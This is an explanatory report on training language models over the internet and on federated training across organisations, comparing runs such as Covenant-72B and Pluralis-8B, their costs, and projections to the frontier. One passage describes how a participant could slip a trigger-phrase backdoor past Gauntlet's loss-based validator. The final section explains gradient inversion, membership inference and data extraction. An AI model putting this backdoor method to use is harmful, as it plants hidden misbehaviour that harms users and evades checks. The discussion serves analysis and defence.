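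Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with each node limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile. At 146-fold compression, one update to a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbps takes over two minutes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbps takes about ten minutes. The reported time would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as high. If so, the run depended on much faster connections than most homes have.

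### Splitting the model between nodes

In all of these methods, each node holds a complete copy of the model. Training usually requires storing at least three numbers per parameter: the weight and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For 10 billion parameters at 32 bits, that is 120 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Anyone could join the Covenant run, but each participant needed access to a very expensive server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs.

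The start-up Pluralis Research splits the model itself across participants' machines, called workers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, which Pluralis divides into consecutive groups called pipeline stages. Each worker holds one stage. In Agora, the system that Avraham and colleagues built, the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B had seven stages, and many workers held a copy of each.

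Separate programs called trainers, which need no GPU, pass data between the workers. A trainer sends a piece of text to a worker in the first stage and gets back that stage's activations, the intermediate numbers that the next stage needs as input. It passes them to a worker in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. The trainer then goes back through the same workers in reverse order so that each can compute the gradient for its own layers. Trainers give more work to faster machines and skip any that have stopped responding.

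Stages don't have to send each other weights, but they do have to send activations, which are large. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives an example from Pluralis' earlier run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model. A sequence of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 megabytes of activations, which take roughly 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. If each of the 32 layers were on a different machine, a single forward pass would take about three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

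Pluralis gets around this by restricting the model. Normally the activations for one token are a list of d numbers, where d is 5,120 for Pluralis-8B. Each layer adds its own output to that list. Pluralis forces every layer's output to be a combination of the same k basic patterns, with k about 51. It does this by writing each output matrix W as

W = ZU<sup>T</sup>

where U holds the k shared patterns and training adjusts only Z. A stage can then send k numbers per token, one for each pattern, and the next stage can rebuild all 5,120 from them. Sender and receiver both already know the parts of the list that don't follow the patterns, so there is no need to send those. The data shrinks about a hundredfold, and in Snewin's example the 5 seconds become 0.05.

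Pluralis calls the compression lossless because nothing is lost in transmission. Any drawback would come from the model's layers having less freedom than those of an ordinary model. Avraham and colleagues report that this didn't harm training in their experiments with models of about a billion parameters, but whether it would limit a much larger model is still unknown.

Workers that hold the same stage also have to keep their weights in agreement. Agora does this by averaging weights, which change slowly enough that an average is still useful when it arrives late. Exchanging gradients would be harder because a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it and would have to arrive before the next one. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5% of their weights in the background, a different 5% each time, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. For one layer group of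 about 310 million parameters, this reduces each exchange from 10 gigabits to half a gigabit.

A worker keeps training while the averaging goes on, so it can't simply overwrite its weights with the result. It adds the correction instead:

new weight = current weight + (average − weight when averaging began)

Say a weight starts the round at 1.00, and the worker has moved it to 0.98 by the time the average comes back as 0.96. The new value is 0.98 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.94, so the worker keeps its own progress and still moves towards the others.

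In a pipeline, a wider model gives each node more time to send its data while it computes. If the width d doubles, the activations double in size, but the computing in each layer roughly quadruples. Avraham and colleagues conclude that slow links should matter less as models grow, though a bigger model may also need more stages, and each extra stage adds another trip over the internet.

Agora was less open and less decentralized than its design suggests. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and kept several of its own machines in every other stage. It also required a connection of at least 200 Mbps and a round trip of at most 80 milliseconds, which would exclude the home in the worked example. The company presents it as an advantage that no participant ever holds the complete weights, but in this run that was true only of the volunteers, because Pluralis saved copies of all seven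 stages.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Pre-training is the hardest stage to distribute. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that developers use to improve reasoning, is much easier to distribute. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely.

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at problems takes most of the GPU time. Machines can do this without communicating with each other, and they send the attempts back as text. A 10,000-token attempt is tens of kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps uplink can send in about a hundredth of a second. Only the machines that update the weights have to exchange gradients, and these can all be in one place.

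The remaining problem is sending the updated weights to every machine. A model of 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each is a 20-gigabyte download, which takes more than five minutes at 500 Mbps. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep generating attempts with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new one arrives.

According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 nodes generating attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect discarded every group of attempts that had all scored the same, since equal scores don't show which approach is better. This meant generating even more attempts, and the scattered machines used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights.

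But reinforcement learning has to start from a model that can already solve some of the problems. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained in the usual way. Small groups can use this method to improve a model together, but they still depend on someone else to pre-train it.

### Carrying on when machines fail

In both DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, every node must reach the exchange before any can continue. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and adds a central program called the syncer that merges their work.

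Each learner trains continuously, without waiting for the others. At regular intervals, the syncer collects one fragment of the weights from the learners that are ready, performs the outer step and sends the result back. It needs only a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, and leaves out any that are broken or too far behind. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last merge. A learner that has been absent for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

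A small quorum keeps the chips busy but can make the model worse. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer was often merging the work of just one learner. They then added a short grace period, in which the syncer uses spare time to wait for slower learners. This raised the score to 37.0 and kept the chips busy all the time.

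The main result comes from a simulation of chip failures at very large scale. The researchers assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which for 2.4 million chips means a failure every 13 seconds. With all the chips in a single learner that had to stop completely at each failure, they spent 18% of their time on useful training. This rose to 40% if the learner could drop the broken part and continue with the rest, which engineers call elastic training, and to 86% with 16 separate learners.

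This happens because a failure interrupts only the learner in which it occurs. Each of the 16 learners has 150,000 chips and does about as well as an ordinary elastic system of that size, which scored 88% in the same simulation.

These percentages come from a simulation of failures, since Google used only thousands of real chips. Google also trained actual models with the simulated failures built in. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 69.7 for one trained by the ordinary elastic method. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight.

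Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Training was about as fast as it would have been in a single data centre, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The researchers call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth.

Decoupled DiLoCo is still unsuited to volunteers at home. For a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps in two data centres, it needs about 430 Mbps to keep the chips computing 90% of the time, even with 4-bit updates. That is far less than the 104,000 Mbps that data parallelism needs, but it is seven times the uplink in the worked example. The syncer also accepts whatever the learners send without checking it, which is fine as long as one company owns them all.

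### What each extra node costs in compute

When many copies of a model train separately and then merge, the model usually learns somewhat less from the same amount of computing than it would in a data centre, even if every node stays busy.

Epoch AI estimates the size of this penalty from a 2025 study of DiLoCo by Zachary Charles and colleagues. It reads their results as showing that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It then extends the trend "naively" to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of about 6.

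One can reproduce the second figure by assuming that each doubling of the nodes adds the same percentage. Going from one to eight takes three doublings, so each one multiplies the cost by the cube root of 1.5, or about 1.145. Going from one to 10,000 takes about 13.3 doublings, and

1.145<sup>13.3</sup> ≈ 6.

Experiments support the figure of 14.5% per doubling for the first three doublings, and the estimate assumes it stays the same for the other ten. If each of those ten added 10% instead, the total would be a factor of about 4, and if each added 20%, it would be more than 9. A factor of 6 is therefore a reasonable guess, but too uncertain to base a budget on.

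Google's newer results suggest that even the penalty for eight nodes may be smaller now. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and eight learners scored roughly the same as ordinary training. When they trained the smallest model for longer, eight learners went from slightly behind ordinary training to slightly ahead of it.

But these tests could easily miss a real penalty. On the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, 1.5 times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 2%. That difference can be smaller than the noise in benchmark scores, even though making up for it would raise the cost of a run by half.

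A plausible reason the penalty grows with the number of nodes is that pseudo-gradients from different learners point in almost unrelated directions, as Google's researchers noticed. Averaging M such updates of equal length gives a result shorter than each of them by a factor of about √M, so with 16 learners the merged update is only about a quarter as long. Some of this shrinkage is good because averaging cancels out noise, but it also means that settings that work for a few learners are wrong for many.

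One fix is to average the lengths and directions of the updates separately, which keeps the merged update at full length. This made no consistent difference with eight learners, but with 16 it raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. So part of the penalty comes from how nodes combine their work, and better methods can reduce it.

The penalty depends on the number of separate copies of the model, which can be much smaller than the number of machines. If 10,000 machines formed 100 groups and each group split one copy among its machines, the same formula would give a penalty of about 2.5 rather than 6. Pipelines like Agora's can form such groups, but they add losses that the formula doesn't include.

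### Checking work from strangers

An open training run also has to deal with people who cheat. Participants may earn rewards for contributing, and sending random numbers takes much less computation than training. Someone could also copy another participant's update or try to sabotage the model.

The Covenant run used a system called Gauntlet, which judges each update by its effect. A program called the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies one participant's update and measures again:

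score = loss before the update − loss after it

A useful update lowers the loss and gets a positive score, while random numbers don't lower the loss and may raise it. The validator can score an update without repeating the training or checking how the participant produced it.

To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant particular pieces of text. The validator compares how much the participant's update improves the model on that text and on other text. Someone who trained on the assigned text should have improved the model more on it. If an update lowers the loss by 0.010 on the assigned text and 0.005 elsewhere, the participant appears to have done the training. If the figures are reversed, the participant probably copied the update from someone else and gets a negative score.

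Testing everyone in every round would be slow, so the validator tests only some participants each time and keeps a running ranking, similar to chess ratings. It also runs quick checks on everyone, such as whether they are working from the current version of the model. The best-ranked updates, up to 20 per round in the Covenant run, go into the average. Before averaging, Lidin and colleagues rescale each update by comparing its length with the median, so that nobody can take over the model by sending an enormous one.

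Pluralis relies more on checking people and software before they join. A central service tests whether a newcomer's machine is fast enough and runs an unmodified copy of the program. It then issues a digital pass that expires unless the service renews it. Only Pluralis's own machines compute the averages, although these include volunteers' weights. Snewin called the software check in the company's earlier run a weak form of verification and wanted to add direct checks on the work.

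Gauntlet's test is stronger because it measures what an update does, but it can only find problems that show up in the loss on ordinary text. A careful attacker could train honestly on the assigned text and also teach the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase. The update would still lower the loss, so the validator would have no reason to reject it.

In both systems, someone also controls who takes part. In Agora it is Pluralis, and in the Covenant run it is whoever operates the validator and sets its rules. Even in a permissionless run, a participant's work may not end up in the model.

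## How far behind the frontier are models trained over the internet?

Covenant-72B, the largest well-documented model that separate parties have pre-trained over the internet, was trained with roughly a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models at the end of 2025. On standard tests it scores about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. To catch up, later runs over the internet would have to grow faster than frontier runs, which are also growing.

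### The main runs so far

In mid-2024, training a model of about a billion parameters over the internet was still a notable achievement. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) reports training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four workers spread over different continents, each of which worked alone for about 67 minutes between exchanges. Less than two years later, Covenant AI had trained a model 65 times as large.

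The table lists the best-known runs since then, using figures from Epoch AI, Lidin and colleagues, and Avraham and colleagues. Avraham and colleagues measured the compute for Pluralis-8B. The compute for the other pre-training runs comes from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants and hardware | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
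| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100 GPUs | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | Approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | – | More than 800 nodes | – |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants in all, about 17 contributing at a time, each with eight or more B200 GPUs | Anyone with the hardware |
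| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 outside machines in all, about 60 at a time, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus 44 run by Pluralis | Anyone with the hardware, if there was room |

INTELLECT-2 doesn't belong in a comparison of pre-training compute, since Prime Intellect began with a finished model from Alibaba.

Covenant's rules let anyone take part, but each participant ran a server with eight B200 GPUs, which few people own. With 17 participants contributing at a time, the run used about 135 GPUs. That is only slightly more than INTELLECT-1's 112, though the B200 is newer and faster than the chips INTELLECT-1 used.

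### How good is Covenant-72B?

After pre-training, Lidin and colleagues tested the model on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, and MMLU covers academic and professional subjects. The comparison models include K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained in an ordinary data centre. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average and the compute calculated from the published figures.

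| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | LLaMA-2-7B | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet | Data centre | Data centre | Data centre | Internet | Internet |
| Compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²² | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
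| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 41.7 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 57.7 | 49.0 |

Covenant-72B matches K2 with slightly less compute and comes within two points of LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. It is also far ahead of the earlier internet-trained models. Psyche Consilience does no better than guessing on MMLU, where each question has four options, despite using more than three times as much compute as LLaMA-2-7B.

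Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in training text, tokenizers and training recipes. Where Covenant-72B falls behind, they suspect that differences in data and recipe are the main reason. The same could be true where it leads. Covenant AI finished pre-training with about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, over a quarter of it examples of instructions and answers, which may have helped with exam-style questions. The results suggest that the training method did no great damage, but better data could have made up for a moderate loss.

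A more serious limitation is that the comparison models are old. LLaMA-2-70B wasn't at the frontier even in 2023. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from the same year, in a group of models trained with around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B's chat version also lags in multi-step reasoning. It follows instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B and beats both on competition mathematics, but it does worse than both on two tests of multi-step reasoning, BBH and MuSR. On MuSR it scores slightly below even the small LLaMA-2-7B. Covenant AI trained the chat version on 14.8 billion further tokens without using the network, and left out reasoning examples when it selected the conversations for this stage. Much of the frontier's progress since early 2025 has come from training models to reason, so Covenant-72B would be well behind even if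 its pre-training matched the frontier's.

Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has a seventh of the parameters but used similar training compute, scores about the same. This suggests that a small training run over the internet produces a model roughly as capable as a small run in a data centre would.

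### What Pluralis-8B showed about ordinary hardware

Pluralis-8B is better evidence about training on consumer hardware than about how capable the resulting models can be. Avraham and colleagues weren't trying to build a leading model, and they judged the run mainly by its speed and training loss.

Over 40 days, outside machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, while the system kept processing around 170,000 tokens per second. The machines had a combined rated capacity of about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly that of 40 H100s, which is very little by industry standards. For each unit of rated capacity, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Avraham and colleagues consider this gap modest for different GPUs connected over the internet, but the same work takes about 1.6 times as much rated capacity as in a cluster.

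The training loss also stayed close to, but slightly above, that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. Both runs used the same compression and the same partial averaging of weights, so the comparison shows only that slow, unreliable machines did little extra harm. It does not measure how much harm the compression itself did. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 steps, while Pluralis-8B continued to 60,000. Pluralis had set the learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the size of each training step, for 154,900 steps.

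Pluralis itself provided much of the run's capacity. The first and last stages, which it ran alone, made up about 30% of the total, and it had 20 more machines in the middle stages. If those were as fast as its other machines, the company provided about 56% of the total.

The run could have had more outside help. Counted by internet address, 612 clients tried to join and only 208 got in, mostly because the run was full. But admitting everyone would have caused problems. Once outsiders joined, the messages that machines use to find each other and coordinate took nine to ten times as long. Adding copies of a stage also makes their weights more likely to drift apart, so Pluralis chose not to add machines to its slowest stage.

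Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule because it had fewer participants than expected. Many people seem willing to contribute a machine with a consumer GPU, but far fewer seem to have a spare server full of B200s.

### Disputed records

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputed Covenant-72B's record in a press release responding to the publicity around that model. The company says it trained DiLoCoX-107B, which has 107 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections in July 2025, and calls it the largest decentralized AI model on record.

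The underlying experiment was much more modest. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from China Mobile and 0G Labs trained a slightly shortened version of an existing model design on 160 GPUs. They emulated a slow network by using software to limit the connections to 1 gigabit per second. The run lasted 4,000 steps and used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with roughly 100 million words, whereas Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens.

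Qi and colleagues don't report the total number of tokens, but their speed sets a limit on it. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second. In a month it would have processed

3,728 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 9.7 billion tokens,

less than 1% of Covenant's total. Matching Covenant at that speed would have taken more than nine years.

The model's final loss also shows how little it had learned. It was 4.20, barely below the 4.27 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model in the same experiments. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, but a fully trained model with 107 billion parameters should have a much lower loss than the smaller one.

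With ordinary synchronization the same model reached a loss of 3.90, which is 0.3 lower. On the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, closing a gap of that size takes about four times as much compute. That factor is very rough, because the curve describes well-planned full runs rather than the first few thousand steps. Qi and colleagues call the loss of quality negligible, but a gap of 0.3 is too large to ignore. Their much-quoted speedup of 357 times is real, but it compares their method with ordinary training over the same slow connection, which managed 10 tokens per second, rather than with training in a data centre.

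DiLoCoX is a useful test of a training method on a large model. It holds a record for parameters only if one includes a brief run on an emulated network. 0G Labs describes the research as peer-reviewed but cites only a preprint. In March 2026 the company said it had begun retraining the model in public and would release the weights and benchmarks, which would allow a proper comparison.

Other supporters exaggerate too. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, presents decentralized networks as a third competitor alongside the United States and China that is already training "frontier-scale models". It says Pluralis used thousands of GPUs, but Avraham and colleagues count 330 outside machines, about 60 of them active at a time.

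### What happened to the networks afterwards

Covenant AI has since left Bittensor, the blockchain network on which it organised its training run. According to *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a report on the German cryptocurrency site BTC-ECHO, Covenant's founder Sam Dare accused the network of "decentralization theatre". He claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had far more control than outsiders realised, and that Covenant had lost payments and moderation rights. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of these claims. Whether or not they are true, Bittensor has lost the team that trained its best-known model.

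Bittensor itself is still running. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release, reports that more than 70 of the network's project teams attended a conference in late September 2026. One of them, Chutes, announced a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model on consumer GPUs and put the cost at $6,500. Pluralis-8B took roughly 100,000 machine-hours, counting the company's own machines. For that many machine-hours, $6,500 would pay only 6.5 cents each, so the Chutes run presumably used far fewer.

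Prime Intellect used decentralized training for INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 but trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI still thinks INTELLECT-3 is a step toward larger decentralized runs, since reinforcement learning is easy to distribute. The choice to centralize may equally mean that a company that can afford a cluster prefers to use one.

### Can internet training catch up?

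In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But it also found that decentralized runs were growing by about 20 times a year, against 5 times a year at the frontier. If both rates continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year, and the time to close it is

years = ln(gap) / ln(decentralized growth / frontier growth)

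which gives

ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5.0 years.

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which fits a gap of about 2,000. The difference hardly matters beside the uncertainty about growth:

| Gap | Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 times | 5 times | 5.0 |
| 2,000 times | 20 times | 5 times | 5.5 |
| 6,000 times | 20 times | 5 times | 6.3 |
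| 1,000 times | 14 times | 5 times | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 5 times | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 5 times | 5 times | Never |

The row with a gap of 6,000 uses Epoch AI's rough estimate that training on 10,000 nodes would take six times as much compute to get the same result. That adds only a little more than a year to the wait, but the wait doubles if decentralized training grows 10-fold a year instead of 20-fold.

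The estimate of 20-fold growth a year looks fragile. It rests on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which would take only about 4.4 years at that rate. Over five full years, the same increase is 14-fold a year. The early projects were also tiny, and a tiny budget is much easier to multiply by 20 than a large one.

Covenant-72B, trained roughly 15 months after INTELLECT-1, used about eight times as much compute, which is growth of about 5 times a year. Had compute grown by 20 times a year since INTELLECT-1, a run in March 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times as much as Covenant-72B. These two runs suggest that decentralized training is keeping pace with the frontier rather than gaining on it. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single large project could bring growth back to 20 times a year.

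Combining Epoch AI's figures gives roughly 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a frontier training run in late 2025. If frontier compute has kept growing 5 times a year, a run in October 2026 would use 1 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2,000 to 4,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. At that growth rate, Covenant-72B would be about five years behind the frontier in training compute.

### Bandwidth or computers?

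Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. To reduce communication, INTELLECT-1 only exchanged updates infrequently and used 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that shrinking the updates further would allow a model eight times as large, and that also sending them in the background would allow one sixteen times as large. If the training text grew in proportion to the model, compute would rise with the square of the model's size, or 256 times, bringing a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

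Covenant-72B partly confirms this. It was about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, yet its participants spent only about 5% of their time communicating. But it was trained on hardly more text, so it used eight times as much compute rather than fifty. More text would have required more machines or a longer run, and Covenant AI was already short of participants.

The supply of computers may be an even tighter constraint than Epoch AI's figures suggest. It credits Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, with an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The details that Lidin and colleagues give point to a lower number. In each round, an average of 16.9 participants took 30 steps, with 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, so a round covered

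16.9 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 200 million tokens.

A round lasted about 1,270 seconds, including communication, so the network processed about 157,000 tokens per second. For a model of 72 billion parameters, that is

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 157,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

This is 13 times lower than Epoch AI's figure and about 4,400 times lower than its figure for a frontier data centre. Epoch AI may have counted what the chips could do in theory, or included machines that weren't contributing to this run.

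### How large could a network become?

To estimate how far growth could go, Epoch AI compares training networks with other projects that have gathered computers from many owners. The largest volunteer project was Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed gives

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

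about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B and similar to GPT-4.

Training a model would be harder for volunteers than folding proteins, because Folding@home's computers could work independently, whereas computers training a model have to keep combining their results. With Epoch AI's penalty for 10,000 nodes, those 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve only as much as about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre. Many volunteers' machines would also be too weak. Even Pluralis, which set out to use consumer hardware, required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory. However, GPUs have improved since Folding@home's peak, so the same number of volunteers could offer more computing power today.

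Epoch AI bases its higher ceiling on Bitcoin, as an estimate of how much investment a decentralized network can attract. It values the equipment that runs the Bitcoin network at about $30 billion, which would be enough to build an AI site of around a gigawatt and train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's existing machines couldn't train the model because their chips are built for mining. A network that reached this ceiling would need $30 billion of new AI hardware, and its owners would need a reason to buy it.

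Epoch AI estimates that the AI hardware already in use worldwide is equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and the largest single data centres each hold less than 2% of that. Some of those chips must sit idle at times. But Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to get only a fraction of them, and companies that own large clusters have little reason to lend them to a rival's training run.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current pace could last three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Decentralized runs are growing 20 times a year, and at that rate, growth by a factor of 50 takes only 1.3 years and growth by a factor of 5,000 takes 2.8. Three to six years matches growth of 4 times a year, which is the rate at which the gap closes.

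The correction strengthens Epoch AI's view that decentralized training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Suppose decentralized training grows 20-fold a year until it reaches the Bitcoin ceiling. After 2.8 years, it would have narrowed a 1,000-fold gap to about 20-fold. Its growth would then stall for lack of computers, and if the frontier kept growing at its current rate, the gap would be back to 100-fold a year later.

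## Can organisations build a joint model without pooling their data?

The training runs described so far spread out the computing, but they relied mostly on public text that a frontier company could also use. Hospitals, banks and government laboratories hold data that such a company can't get. If they can train a model on it jointly without handing it over, they may be able to build a useful one with much less computing.

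Organisations can repeatedly average copies of one model, which works best when their data are alike, or they can train separate specialists and join them once at the end, which works best when their data differ.

### How federated averaging works

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described federated averaging in a paper first posted in 2016. In each round, participants train copies of the server's current model on their own records for several steps, and the server averages the parameters they send back.

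The average gives each participant a share in proportion to its data. Jiang and colleagues write the rule, in slightly different notation, as

θ<sub>new</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>θ<sub>N</sub>, with w<sub>i</sub> = n<sub>i</sub> / (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>N</sub>)

where θ<sub>i</sub> is what participant i sends back and n<sub>i</sub> is its number of records. Suppose that three hospitals of unequal size start a round with one of the model's parameters at 1.00:

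| Hospital | Records | Share | Parameter after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.20 |

The new value is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.948. Every record counts equally, as it would in a pooled dataset. But although training on hospital C's records raised the value, C gets back a lower one than it started with.

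DiLoCo is a close relative of this method that gives every node an equal share and adds momentum.

### When the owners' data differ

Pooled training also outvotes a minority, but federated averaging adds a problem that researchers call client drift. While each participant trains alone, its copy of the model moves towards whatever suits its own data, and the average of these copies can be wrong for the combined data.

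Take two hospitals of equal size and a model with a single parameter θ. The first hospital's loss is θ², which is lowest at 0. The second's is 9(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and rises much more steeply on either side. On the pooled data, the best value is where the slopes cancel:

2θ + 18(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.9.

If both hospitals train until their own loss stops falling, they send back 0 and 1, which the server averages to 0.5. Every later round also produces 0.5. If they instead exchange results after each small step, the average follows the slope of the pooled loss and settles at 0.9. Exchanging results less often therefore makes slow connections workable but increases drift.

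The remedies Luo and colleagues list include FedProx, which adds a penalty for moving far from the shared model, and SCAFFOLD, which estimates how far each participant's data will pull its training off course and corrects for that. Neither can remove the conflict when two participants need different values for the same parameter.

With large language models, drift seems to be manageable. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which four US Department of Energy supercomputers fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on chemistry tasks. The researchers deliberately gave each site different kinds of task, such as reactions at one and property prediction at another. Over eight rounds, the joint model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, below that of every site's own model, so joining helped each site. Measuring how much, if at all, the split worsened the result would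 require comparing the joint model with one trained on the whole dataset in one place.

In Sherpa.ai's *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), federated fine-tuning came close to central training and beat training at a single institution, even though the institutions' data differed. The result is encouraging, but Sherpa.ai sells the platform it tested.

Fine-tuning a model jointly may also be easier than training one from scratch. All the copies start from the same capable model and usually train only a small adapter, so they have less room to drift apart.

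### What the updates reveal

Keeping records at home doesn't keep everything in them private, because an update depends on the records behind it. Sometimes one can work backwards exactly. Suppose that a model's first layer computes

z = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + b

from a patient's measurements x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on. A small change to w<sub>1</sub> has x<sub>1</sub> times the effect of the same change to b, so the gradient for w<sub>1</sub> is x<sub>1</sub> times the gradient for b. If x<sub>1</sub> is the patient's age, and the two gradients are 1.26 and 0.02, anyone who sees them can divide and learn that the patient is 63.

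This method is exact only when the update comes from a single patient. Training on many records over many steps makes individual records harder to reconstruct, but attackers can also try to infer whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the data comes from a cancer clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) finds federated language models vulnerable to this attack, even though participants typically share only adapters or other small sets of weights.

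The finished model can also leak training data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FlexOlmo* with a collection of mathematical documents. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents, had it generate ten continuations of each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was nearly identical to the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a model trained only on the collection, and 0.7% from a larger model that included that model as one part. The rate was 0.1% for a model that was not trained on the collection, because some texts are easy to guess.

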